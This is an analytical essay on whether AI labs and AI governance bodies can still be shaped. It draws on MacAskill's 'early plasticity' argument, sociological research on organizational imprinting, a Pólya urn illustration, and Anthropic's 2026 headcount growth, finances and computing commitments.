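# Whether the formative window for AI institutions has already closed

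## What it means for an institution to have a formative window

People who want to shape how artificial intelligence develops disagree about where to focus their effort. The companies that build the most capable systems now employ thousands of people and are valued at around a trillion dollars or more, while many of the bodies meant to govern them are just a few years old or exist only as proposals.

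One camp concludes that the AI companies are already hard to change, so efforts to shape AI institutions should focus on the newer bodies. Another replies that the companies still change course often and make the most important decisions. Both rely on an older idea that organizations are easiest to shape when young and that their founding affects them long afterwards. Sociologists call these lasting effects imprinting, and the moral philosopher William MacAskill wrote the best-known popular version of the idea.

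### The terms, with a choir

The *formative window* of an institution is the period when people can easily set its rules, aims and habits, and when those choices tend to last. A club that rewrites its rules every month is easy to influence, but it is not in a formative window because the changes don't last.

Suppose a dozen people start an amateur choir and rehearse on Tuesdays because that is the only day they can get a hall. Those first weeks are the choir's formative window, when a casual remark can settle how the group will run. Ten years later, the choir has sixty members and a better hall that is free all week, but it still rehearses on Tuesdays. The Tuesday rehearsal is an *imprint*, a feature that an organization takes on during its formative window and keeps after the conditions that produced it have gone.

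*Plasticity* is how much an institution's rules and habits change in response to a given effort. Moving a choir's rehearsals to Thursdays would take one sentence in its first month, but a season of argument years later. If the conductor then resigns and half the altos threaten to follow, everything is open for discussion again for a few weeks. Those weeks are a *sensitive period*, when an institution is highly susceptible to outside influence. Such periods can come at the founding or much later. *Leverage* is the lasting effect of one added unit of effort, compared with the same effort spent elsewhere. For example, someone could compare the lasting effect of an evening spent lobbying this choir with that of an evening spent on a new one forming across town.

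### Early plasticity, later rigidity

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. He compares present society to molten glass, which a glassblower can work into many shapes until it cools. He calls the general pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" (p. 43, quoted in Schliesser 2022). *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser 2022) lists this among the contentious claims on which a key strain of the book's argument rests.

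The glass stands for a whole society. MacAskill spoke more plainly about single institutions when he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *Will MacAskill*, that "you get moments of plasticity during the formation of a new institution". He gave the Christian church and the United States Constitution as examples where a set of norms then locked in.

The reasoning goes roughly like this. A new institution has few rules, no precedents and nobody whose job depends on either, so a small effort can settle a great deal. Later decisions build on the early ones, and after a while undoing an early choice means undoing whatever rests on it. A change made early should therefore last longer than an equal change made late. MacAskill has a formula for why this matters, which he created with Aron Vallinder and which Teruji Thomas developed further:

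value of an outcome = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is how good or bad the outcome is, on average, while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency depends on whether, and for how long, the same outcome would have come about anyway. Early action scores well on persistence if the pattern holds, but it scores well on contingency only where the founders could really have chosen differently.

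MacAskill's historical cases fit the pattern to different degrees. The drafters of the US Constitution took about four months, and their text is still in force. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the California Law Review, divides the document's life into equal thirds and counts fifteen amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the last. The Christian canon took far longer to settle. According to the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, a fourth-century Greek Bible still includes two books, Barnabas and The Shepherd, that are not in today's New Testament, so a formative window can evidently stay open for centuries. In 1945, American officers hastily chose the 38th parallel to divide Korea, and the effects have lasted. By 2018, output per head was about $37,900 in the South and $1,600 in the North, though the northern statistics are unreliable,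 according to the notes.

The record of constitutional amendments does not fit the cooling-glass analogy well. Ten of the first fifteen amendments were ratified together in 1791. After the twelfth, in 1804, the states ratified none for sixty-one years, then ratified three within five years at the end of the Civil War. That looks like a sensitive period eight decades after the founding. Counting amendments also misses changes made without new text. Judges used the Civil War amendments to apply much of the Bill of Rights to state governments, which changed the system more than most formal amendments have. Some slowing is also to be expected, since people fix the most obvious gaps first.

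Other constitutions raise a harder problem for the argument, because they show that age alone does not make a constitution rigid. Americans have frequently revised and even replaced their state constitutions, as the Harvard Gazette recounts in *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026); one delegate to a nineteenth-century convention in Missouri wanted a rewrite every fourteen years. The legal scholars Versteeg and Zackin compared state constitutions with national ones around the world and found that frequent amendment or overhaul was the norm for both. The federal text is hard to change largely because its drafters required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states to agree, so its rigidity is itself an imprint of its founding. For any other institution, the comparable facts are who may change the rules and how many of them must consent,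 and these can differ widely between two institutions of the same age.

Companies are an awkward fit too. MacAskill's examples of durable institutions are a church, a constitution and some very old universities, and in the same interview he gave the 200 biggest corporations a half-life of ten years. At that rate, a quarter of today's 200 would still be in the group after twenty years, and about 3 percent after fifty. A norm established in a company may be short-lived simply because the company doesn't stay prominent for long.

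AI companies might be an exception, because their decisions can outlast them in the systems they build. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, MacAskill agreed that even at the leading companies, only a few people have primary responsibility for the personality of their AI systems. He thought their choices could set precedents for the character of far more capable systems. If he is right, the lasting effects of early decisions would be found partly in the models and only partly in the firm. This is a conjecture about the future, however, and none of his historical cases bears on it directly.

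The argument also supports hurrying less than it seems to. Stein, in a review of *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, stresses that MacAskill wants to keep the glass fluid and avoid locking in the present generation's values. Benjamin Franklin's will illustrates the danger. It left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for up to two hundred years, and after inflation the Boston fund multiplied 78-fold and the Philadelphia fund 36-fold. But Franklin had tied the money to craft apprentices, and MacAskill thinks a broader purpose would have done more good. An early imprint can therefore outlast its usefulness. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill leaned in 2022 towards building up resources for action decades later, rather than working immediately on AI policy that would matter only if very capable systems came soon. His later remarks about AI character put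 much more weight on the near term.

### Three meanings of "closed"

Someone who says the window at the labs has closed may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A formative window is closed in the *absolute* sense when change has become impossible. In neuroscience, *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* draws a related distinction, reserving the term "critical period" for a sensitive period in which essential experience alters performance permanently. Very few institutions are closed in the absolute sense. Even the US Constitution can still change. In 1982 Gregory Watson, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, came across an amendment on congressional pay that James Madison had proposed in 1789 and that too few states had ratified. He argued in a term paper that the states could still ratify it, then started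 writing to senators. By 1992 enough states had ratified it, and it became the Twenty-Seventh Amendment.

In one sense, an institution's formative window has closed when changing the institution takes more effort than it once did. Watson's campaign, for example, took a decade. The window has closed somewhat in this sense for almost any organization past its first year, so the claim is easy to establish but not much help to someone deciding where to work.

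An institution is closed in the *comparative* sense when effort spent on it now yields less than the same effort spent elsewhere. A lab could therefore become closed overnight, without changing any of its own rules, because a government has set up a new regulator and begun to hire.

An example with invented numbers shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. An engineer has one year to work on getting AI developers to publish reports of serious incidents. She can push for this rule at an established lab or on a standards committee that is drafting its first text. The top row of the table shows what the same year of work would have achieved when the lab was new.

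| Where the year goes | Chance of success | Years the rule would last | Expected years of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab, when it had ten staff | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |
| The lab today | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| The new committee | 20% | 15 | 3.0 |

The lab's window is still open in the absolute sense, because the engineer has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding there. It has closed in terms of effort, because she now needs four years to achieve what once took one, if results grow in proportion to effort. It has also closed in the comparative sense, because the same work could be expected to achieve six times as much at the committee, so choosing the lab could be a mistake even if she succeeds there.

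The ranking is fragile, though. The table treats a year of the rule as equally valuable in both places. Suppose the committee's standard is voluntary and the weaker developers ignore it, while the lab's rule covers the most capable model in the world, so a year of the rule does ten times as much good at the lab. The lab then scores 5 against the committee's 3, and its window is open in the comparative sense although it has closed in the cost sense. Or suppose the committee would have adopted the rule two years later without her. Her work then adds two years of the rule instead of fifteen, her expected contribution there falls to 0.4, and the lab comes out slightly ahead even on its original figures. Crowding also matters because leverage concerns the next unit of effort, and a committee that already has a hundred experts pushing for the same clause may gain little from one more.

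### The institutions and their ages

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Standards bodies gather experts from industry, government and elsewhere to write technical specifications, which companies follow by choice unless a law or a contract obliges them to. Regulators have legal power to make or enforce rules. Government testing institutes examine models for dangerous capabilities, but mostly have no power to compel anyone. International bodies let states pool evidence or agree on common commitments.

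For OpenAI and Anthropic the founding years below are those that Asianet Newsable gives in *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*.

| Institution | Kind | Founding year | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (as DeepMind; Google bought it in 2014) | Frontier lab | 2010 | 16 |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | 2015 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 2021 | 5 |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards | Standards body | 2017 | 9 |
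| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, its European counterpart | Standards body | 2021 | 5 |
| European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Regulator | 2024 | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute (at first the AI Safety Institute) | Testing institute | 2023 | 3 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (at first the US AI Safety Institute) | Testing institute | 2023 | 3 |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | International body | 2025 | 1 |

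AI labs and the bodies that govern them overlap in age more than talk of old labs and young governors suggests. Anthropic is four years younger than the international standards committee and the same age as the European one. Gulf News, in *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*, describes the company as the work of OpenAI defectors worried about AI safety. It ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026 worth about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic and the European committee have plainly developed differently over the same five years.

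Biologists ran into a similar difficulty with young birds, which form a lasting attachment to whatever they follow soon after hatching. According to the chapter *Imprinting and Attachment*, maturation helps to start this sensitive period, but it ends because the bird becomes familiar with what it has seen. Researchers had supposed that a window simply opened and shut early in the chick's life, which the chapter says did not follow from the evidence. The parallel proves nothing about institutions, but it suggests looking at what an institution has already taken on, such as customers, precedents, contracts and staff with settled habits, before looking at its age. A two-year-old regulator that has issued its main rules may be harder to change than a nine-year-old committee that has yet to reach the contentious part of its agenda.

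Several of the newer bodies were also created inside much older ones. The American testing center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which dates from 1901, and the European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which dates from 1958. The international standards committee follows the procedures of two parent organizations, which date from 1906 and 1947. Anyone who joins one of these bodies early can influence what it says about AI, but people who had never heard of AI decided long ago how it votes, hires and publishes.

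## How founding conditions persist in organizations and how they fade

The idea that an organization keeps the marks of its origins for decades goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 chapter *Social Structure and Organizations*, in James March's *Handbook of Organizations*. Stinchcombe pointed out that organizations of a given kind tend to appear in bursts, and that members of the same burst still resemble each other long afterwards. He argued that this happens because founders build with the technology, law, labor and management ideas of their day, and what they build tends to last. According to the entry *Imprinting* in *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management*, historical evidence gathered since then largely supports him, showing that organizations from the same generation and region are unusually alike.

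Stinchcombe gave several reasons why an old form might survive. It may still be the best way to do the job. Interests, traditions and a supporting ideology may have grown up around it. Or the organization may face so little competition that a poor form does it no harm. A form that survives because it still works best hardly counts as an imprint, since anyone starting today would choose it too.

### What counts as an imprint

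Researchers went on to use "imprinting" loosely, for almost any case of the past affecting the present. In 2013, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the literature and proposed a stricter definition, which *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) takes as its starting point. Under this definition, an organization goes through a brief period of unusual susceptibility to its surroundings, takes on features that reflect them, and keeps those features even though the surroundings later change a great deal. This persistence is the hardest part to demonstrate, because a firm that keeps its old habits in an unchanged world may have no reason to drop them.

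Path dependence is different from imprinting, though people often confuse them. A process is path-dependent when early events, often accidental ones, make more events of the same kind likelier, so that the outcome depends on the order in which things happened. Suppose the choir that rehearsed on Tuesdays because it could get a hall on no other night was left forty copies of *Messiah* in its first year. A second Handel concert would then be cheaper than any other, the concerts would draw singers who liked Handel, and those singers would vote for more of it. The Tuesday rehearsals are an imprint because a different group of founders that autumn would have faced the same limit on halls. The Handel repertoire is a result of path dependence, since with a different bequest the choir might have ended up singing gospel.

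Political scientists use the term *critical juncture* for a short period, usually at the start of a path-dependent process, when several outcomes are possible and a few people's choices determine which one happens. One example is the 1945 decision by American officers to divide Korea at the 38th parallel.

The distinction matters to anyone hoping to influence a young institution. An imprint in the strict sense comes from the surroundings, so other founders in the same place and year would probably have produced something similar. In the terms of MacAskill's formula, its persistence is high but its contingency may be low. The stronger the evidence that organizations of one generation resemble each other, the less likely it is that a particular founder or campaigner made the difference.

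The sociologist Victoria Johnson challenged this part of the tradition in a 2007 study of the founding of the Paris Opera in the seventeenth century. In her account, as Favero and colleagues summarize it, the founder selected and combined elements from his surroundings, and other powerful parties helped or blocked him. On that view, both the founder and these other parties have real choices when an organization is founded. The management historians Kipping and Üsdiken replied that she had applied modern notions such as "stakeholder power" to a period in which their meaning is doubtful.

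Marquis and Tilcsik also dropped the assumption that the founding is the only sensitive period. An organization can become susceptible again whenever internal or external changes make it willing, or force it, to bring in new elements. *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker 2025) uses company archives to trace Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments, from 1846 to 1990. Some of the firm's features survived the Second World War, when it lost staff and written know-how and then had to rebuild in a very different environment. Becker concentrates on the founder, Carl Zeiss, and his later partner Ernst Abbe, who had a major effect on the firm during a separate sensitive period. Abbe began working with Zeiss only in 1866, when the firm was twenty years old, older than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is now. The case shows that a firm can take a lasting imprint after its first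 few years, though a single case can't show how common this is.

Favero and colleagues collect from the reviews several ways an imprint can change over time. It may persist but serve a new function. It may grow stronger, for instance because people committed to a course keep adding to their commitment. It may decay after a change of management, a run of poor results, or a search for ideas far from the organization's existing business. Or it may blend with a later imprint until neither is recognizable on its own.

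### Why early choices stick

Hiring is probably the most ordinary way founding conditions persist. Founders choose people who suit the organization, people who wouldn't suit it don't apply, and some of those hired despite a poor fit leave. After a few years, most of the staff like the arrangements the founders made, and they choose the next recruits. Favero and colleagues cite a study of management teams by Christine Beckman and Diane Burton, who found that experienced founders tend to attract experienced managers, and that firms that start with a more complex departmental structure end up with a more complete one.

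Routines reinforce each other. An employer who spends heavily on training gets more for the money if few people leave, and an employer whose staff stay for years has more reason to train them. Baron, Burton and Hannan use this example in *The Road Taken* (1996) to explain why personnel practices come in bundles. If a new manager cuts the benefits that kept people from leaving, the training budget stops making sense. A proposal to change one rule therefore often leads to an argument about several others.

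People who gain from the existing arrangement also help preserve it. Warren Boeker argued in 1989 that a firm's first strategy tends to last when it has given one department unusual influence. If the founders wanted to be first to market, for example, the research department gained power early and could defend that strategy later. Whether the strategy lasted also depended on how much of the firm the founding managers still owned.

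Outsiders influence a new firm because founders usually borrow a model that recruits and investors already regard as legitimate. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that 42.3 percent of young Silicon Valley firms in medical technology or research began with a model close to that of academic science, with elite recruits and a lot of autonomy, compared with 1.6 percent of those in other industries. People who take a job on those terms feel that the firm has made them a promise, even if nobody wrote it down, and a later manager who wants to introduce time sheets has to break it.

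Michael Hannan and John Freeman built these pressures into a theory of *structural inertia* in 1984. They argued that customers, investors and staff prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do, both of which require an organization to keep roughly the same structure from day to day. The organizations that survive therefore mostly have stable structures, which are hard to change. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age and size, and to be strongest in an organization's core: its stated goals, form of authority, basic technology and approach to the market.

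They also defined an organization as inert if it reorganizes more slowly than the world around it changes. A company in a fast-moving industry could replace its structure every eighteen months and still count as inert, so frequent reorganization is weak evidence that a company is easy to shape.

Reorganization is risky too. Stinchcombe observed that new organizations fail more often than old ones, partly because their staff are still learning their roles and have to rely on strangers. Hannan and Freeman argued that an older organization that changes its core in effect becomes new again. Later researchers separated the disruption of changing from the merits of the new arrangement, since a change can be disruptive even when the new arrangement is better.

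Suppose a firm has a 3 percent risk of failing each year under its old structure. It adopts a better one, but the risk rises to 12 percent in the first year, then falls to 8 percent in the second, 5 percent in the third and 2 percent from then on. The firm has a 67 percent chance of surviving ten years, compared with 74 percent if it had changed nothing. It takes about twenty years for the change to improve the firm's overall chance of survival. Managers who refuse a sensible reform may be protecting their own positions, but they may also have made a similar calculation.

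### What happened to Silicon Valley's blueprints

The most detailed evidence on young technology companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which Baron and Hannan started in 1994. The researchers listed 676 Silicon Valley technology firms that were at most about ten years old and had more than ten employees. They wrote to 250 of them, and 109 agreed to take part. Further rounds brought the total to 173. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

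Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organizational model or blueprint in mind, and asked the current chief executive whether they had one now. Two researchers, working separately, then coded the answers on three dimensions: what attaches employees to the firm, how managers select them, and how managers control the work. These dimensions allow 36 combinations, but the firms clustered in a few, and Baron and colleagues distinguish five basic models.

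| Model | What attaches employees | Basis for hiring | Control of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | Belonging to the firm | Fit with the others | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the role | Formal procedures |
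| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss, in person |

In the first 100 firms, the model the founder described helped to predict which personnel policies the company adopted and when, and how soon it hired a full-time human resources manager. A later result comes closer to showing an imprint, because the founder's original blueprint was strongly related to how much management and administration a firm had at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's blueprint was unrelated to it. This also counts against the suspicion that founders misremembered the past to match the present, since the current executive's account should then have fitted better.

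The blueprints themselves lasted less well. Among firms whose founder was still chief executive, 64.3 percent had not changed on any of the three dimensions, compared with 23.6 percent of firms run by somebody else, most of which were still in their first decade. Some of these changes may be noise, since researchers had to assign an interviewee's rambling answer to a single category. Even so, founders' intentions do not seem to have become fixed. The administrative structure that grew out of those intentions seems to have lasted better, and it could stay in place after the chief executive had stopped believing in them.

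Among 101 firms with usable data from 1991 to 1995, Baron and colleagues found that those that changed their model had higher staff turnover, and that turnover in turn hurt revenue growth. The departures were concentrated among long-serving employees. This fits the explanation that people left because the firm had abandoned what they joined it for, rather than the alternative the researchers considered, that recruits arrived expecting the old model and left quickly when they found the new one. It also suggests how a change of model can become permanent, since the people who leave are those who remember the old model and would argue for it.

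Rigoglioso (2007) reported for Stanford's business school that, in a 2006 follow-up, firms that altered the founder's employment blueprint, the understanding of what it meant to work there, were three times more likely to fail than firms that kept it. Their long-term stock valuations were also nearly six times lower. Hiring an outside chief executive did not by itself significantly raise the failure rate at these firms, though it temporarily slowed stock price growth.

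Those effects are large, but some of the causation may run the other way. The researchers could not tell exactly when a firm had changed its model, so high turnover might have prompted the change. Founders and executives also told interviewers that they sometimes tightened controls under pressure from investors during a financial squeeze, and firms in that position are more likely to fail whatever they do about personnel. Baron and colleagues call their findings on turnover suggestive, not definitive, and the same caution seems right for the threefold difference in failure.

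The project's findings about growth are the most relevant to AI companies. According to Hannan, the star and commitment models helped start-ups and formal controls work better in larger companies, but moving from one to the other is dangerous. Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996) had already found, in *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, that the star and commitment models were less stable than the engineering model. A research laboratory that recruits elite scientists probably belongs with the star firms, so its founding arrangements would be of a kind that growing companies often abandon. But the sample consists of small Silicon Valley firms in the 1990s, none of them close to the size of today's frontier labs.

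### Old rules, new uses

For much of the twentieth century, some American states let banks open branches and others did not. A bank founded where branching was legal had to learn to coordinate several offices, while one founded elsewhere could get by without that skill. In *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, Marquis found that, controlling for present conditions, banks founded where branching was legal were still more likely to acquire other firms in recent years. So were banks founded in states with more economic resources. His interpretation is that a bank used to running branches has an advantage in absorbing another company.

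If he is right, the imprint survived by acquiring a new use. The lawmakers who allowed branching were not trying to produce banks that would buy up their rivals decades later. A founding rule can thus have a lasting effect that nobody intended, which is a good reason to doubt that the people who write an institution's early rules control their long-term results.

In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) report an ethnography of a social venture, a business with a social purpose, whose founders left soon after starting it. The founders' imprint outlasted them because members kept reinforcing the founders' values among themselves. New leaders then reworked the imprint and joined it to their own aims. De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a *sedimented* imprint, with later layers resting on earlier ones. The original layer remained, but it was expressed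 differently and served a different purpose. Because the study covers only one organization, it can establish that this process happens but not how often.

### Reasons for doubt

Studies that include only surviving firms can overstate how often founding models persist. Most studies of employment systems compare organizations that have already lasted a long time, as Baron and colleagues complained in 1996. Suppose that half of a hundred new firms abandon their founding model, and that 60 percent of these fail, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Sixty firms are left, and forty of them still have the founding model. A researcher who studies only these survivors will find that two-thirds kept their founding model, although only half of the original hundred did. The Stanford project reduced this bias by reaching companies young, but didn't remove it, because a firm needed about ten employees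 to get onto the main list and some had closed by the time the project sent its letters.

It is also hard to separate the effects of what founders did from the effects of when they did it. Firms that start in the same year are shaped by the same labor market, legal system and management fashions, as well as by their founders' beliefs. The Stanford researchers limited their sample to one region and a narrow span of years, so differences between their firms can't come from differences in era, but they can say little about other times or places. Marquis's bank study, by contrast, captures the founding environment but provides less evidence about founders.

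An imprint is also harder to identify while the founder is still in charge. Teresa Nelson found in 2003 that founders have more influence on companies that have gone public if they remain chief executive, but that influence may not be an imprint. An imprint is supposed to outlast the conditions that produced it. When the person who set a company's rules still runs the company, those conditions haven't gone, so nobody can yet tell whether the rules persist because of an imprint or because the founder still wants them.

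Favero and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that many researchers measure founding conditions and later outcomes and then assume that imprinting connects them, without examining what happened in between. In their view, much of what happened in between is politics. Founders defend their view of the business against colleagues who want to replace it, and each side mobilizes support and tells the company's history in a way that suits it. Managers can also use a dead founder in these disputes. *Enrolling Deceased Founders in Times of Change or Discontinuity* (2025) draws attention to research on managers who invoke founder figures to promote change, not only to resist it.

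If persistence takes this much work, a founding norm is only as secure as the people who keep it up. The choir, for example, still rehearses on Tuesdays partly because three founding members object whenever someone suggests Thursday. This dependence makes early effort look less valuable than the simple version of the theory implies, because winning the argument in the first year does not settle it. It also makes later effort look more promising, since newcomers can join the people who maintain the norm or outnumber them.

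Founders might choose to leave a lasting capacity for change. Bryant (2014) argues that founding teams naturally develop a shared memory of the venture's history, in which each member knows what the others remember, and that by partly designing this memory they could improve the venture's long-term ability to adapt. This theoretical model has not yet been tested, but it suggests that a strong imprint, usually linked to rigidity, could instead help a firm keep reconsidering its habits for decades.

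### An urn as an illustration

The *Pólya urn*, a simple mathematical model, shows how much more early effort can matter than late effort, even if nobody resists change. It models path dependence, not imprinting, because the urn has no surroundings to reflect. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real organization.

Suppose an urn holds n balls, a share p of them red and the rest blue. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats this forever. The balls can represent precedents in an organization, red for careful decisions and blue for hasty ones. Each time people follow a precedent, they create another like it.

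There are pn red balls at the start. The next draw adds a red ball with probability p, so the expected number of red balls afterwards is pn + p, out of n + 1 in total. The expected share of red is then

(pn + p) / (n + 1) = p

which is the share the urn started with. The same reasoning applies to every later draw, so the expected final share always equals the current share.

Now someone slips in one extra red ball before the drawing begins. The share of red becomes (pn + 1) / (n + 1), and the expected final share rises by

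(pn + 1) / (n + 1) − p = (1 − p) / (n + 1)

When an urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, p is 0.5. Adding one red ball to an urn of 10 raises the expected final share of red by 0.5/11, or about 0.045. Adding one to an urn of 1,000 raises it by 0.5/1,001, or about 0.0005, roughly a ninetieth as much. Someone would have to add 100 red balls to the larger urn to match the effect of that one early ball in the smaller urn.

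A late ball shifts the expected share less only because the large urn already holds so many balls. The urn has no resistance to change, so any structural inertia would reduce the ball's effect further. The shift is permanent, in that the expected share stays at its new level.

The small urn is also much less predictable. If many people each started with five red balls and five blue ones, their final shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with about 0.016 if they started with 500 of each. Adding one ball to the small urn changes the expected share by 0.045, but chance alone typically moves it by about three times as much. The person who adds that ball has far more effect than the person who arrives late, but she could never tell from the outcome whether she had made any difference.

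Real organizations differ from the urn in ways that mostly favor later effort. They suffer shocks. If 990 balls are removed at random from the urn of 1,000, ten remain, and adding one red ball again raises the red share by about 0.045 on average. A merger or the sudden departure of half the staff might have a similar effect, and this would be a sensitive period in Marquis and Tilcsik's sense. Organizations can also change deliberately, whereas the urn's balls accumulate by chance. Members can notice where their precedents are heading, discard a whole class of them at one meeting, or change the rule by which old decisions shape new ones.

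The urn model also assumes that an organization never fails. If a young organization has an even chance of failing before its norms have any lasting effect, the expected gain from the early ball falls by half, to about 0.023. New organizations fail more often than established ones, so the model overstates the value of early effort most when n is small.

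## Staff growth, capital commitments and government contracts at the labs

The frontier labs have been about doubling their staff every year, so their earliest employees soon make up a small share of the total. The labs have also signed computing contracts that run into the 2030s, and Anthropic has spent much of 2026 in court against one of its customers, the US Defense Department. Growth, long contracts and government business can each make a lab harder to change, but each can also make change easier by giving power to people who had no part in writing the lab's early rules.

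Anthropic is the best documented of the frontier labs because it had to publish a prospectus before it could list its shares. OpenAI has postponed its listing, and Google DeepMind is a unit of a much larger company.

### Newcomers in the majority

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* uses the same number for the listing in November. The headcount a year earlier has to be estimated from yearly revenue per employee, which rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That implies a staff of around 2,000 in September 2025, and the company would then have grown to about 2.6 times its size in twelve months.

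The figures for OpenAI are less well supported. Reuters' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relayed a March 2026 Financial Times report that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, with most new hires going into product development, engineering, research and sales. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not confirm their account.

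Suppose a lab's headcount doubles every year and a tenth of its staff leave every year. Of an original 1,000 people, 900 are still there after one year in a staff of 2,000, 810 after two years in a staff of 4,000, and 729 after three years in a staff of 8,000. The share of staff who date from three years earlier is

(0.9 / 2)³ ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. The departure rate is an assumption, but it matters less than the growth. If nobody left, the share would be 12.5 percent, and if a fifth left every year it would be 6.4 percent. Anthropic has recently grown faster than the lab in this example. With 10 percent leaving, 1,800 of its 2,000 employees from September 2025 would remain a year later, so about two-thirds of the staff would have been there for less than a year.

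Growth of this kind could make a lab harder to change, as Hannan and Freeman's theory of structural inertia predicts. Forty researchers can change a release rule in one conversation, but a company of 5,300 needs a written policy, managers who apply it and software that checks compliance. Anyone who wants to change the rule later has to change those too. Each person also has less influence over the decision.

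The people who would have defended the old rule from memory are now a minority. Whether that matters depends on what the newcomers do, because the dilution calculation is based only on headcount and a norm can pass from one person to another. One example is a norm that all the original staff share, such as holding a release until the safety tests are finished. If newcomers adopt it at the same rate as existing staff hold it, everyone will still hold it three years later, however fast the company grows. If they adopt it only four-fifths as often, the share of staff who hold it falls by 11 percent a year (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.89), to about 70 percent after three years. If no newcomers adopt it, only the original staff will still hold it, and they will be 9 percent of the total.

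Whether a norm survives fast growth depends mostly on recruitment and training. In a year of heavy hiring, the people in charge of these influence most of the staff at once.

Public evidence on how well newcomers absorb the old norms is limited and mixed. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told NPR that many people joined Anthropic because safety was "the guiding light". Such recruits already hold the norm when they arrive. But a company worth more than a trillion dollars also attracts people who would have joined any company that valuable. Later leaders might also rework the norm, as they did at the social venture De Cuyper and colleagues studied. People at a lab could keep talking about "safety" but come to mean by it that a team has completed the release checklist.

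Employee wealth complicates this further. NPR puts the staff's combined equity at an estimated $232 billion. If that includes the seven co-founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, everyone else has at most $92 billion, or about $17 million each on average. An employee with $17 million in shares loses $1.7 million on paper if postponing a release lowers the price by 10 percent, and some employees probably think about that when they discuss a postponement. But money also makes people more independent. Non-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and someone with a million dollars in the bank risks less by arguing with her manager or resigning.

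The longest-serving employees, who carry the early norms, probably also hold the most stock, which makes them the freest to leave. A departure rate of 10 percent may therefore underestimate how many of them leave.

Headcount might be a poor guide at Anthropic because its Claude models now do much of the coding. Mint reports from the prospectus that they produced 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. If MacAskill is right that models carry early decisions forward, every new engineer would encounter the habits trained into Claude from their first day, and hiring wouldn't dilute those habits. The few people who train Claude would also be the ones choosing them.

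### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express) lists Anthropic's results from 2023 to 2025. The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque takes the latest figures from an amended November filing (Lévesque 2026, in *Public Good or Private Gain?*).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion |
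| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.26 billion |

The far larger losses in some headlines are mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from notes that investors could swap for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. On operations alone, Anthropic made its first quarterly profit, close to $1 billion, in the spring. The nine-month total implies it lost nearly $600 million the following quarter.

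Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are much bigger than any of these figures, though published totals differ. In September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic's IPO filings* that the company had obligations of $518 billion for cloud services, computing and infrastructure. Mint later reported a total of $900.9 billion for all long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due through 2030. New deals and a wider definition may each explain part of the difference. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years and found that Anthropic cannot cancel most of them.

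| Commitment | Amount | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud computing | $111 billion | Owed "regardless of actual usage" |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion | Owed on the same terms |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Owed on the same terms |
| Nvidia chips rented from Nscale and Lambda, to 2033 and 2034 | Up to $86 billion | A maximum, so the bill may be lower |
| Further agreements | $150–175 billion | No fixed dollar amount |

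Because of its firm contracts, Anthropic can't become a much smaller company that trains fewer models unless it defaults or persuades its suppliers to renegotiate. A founder who concluded in 2022 that the company should shrink could have acted on that within months.

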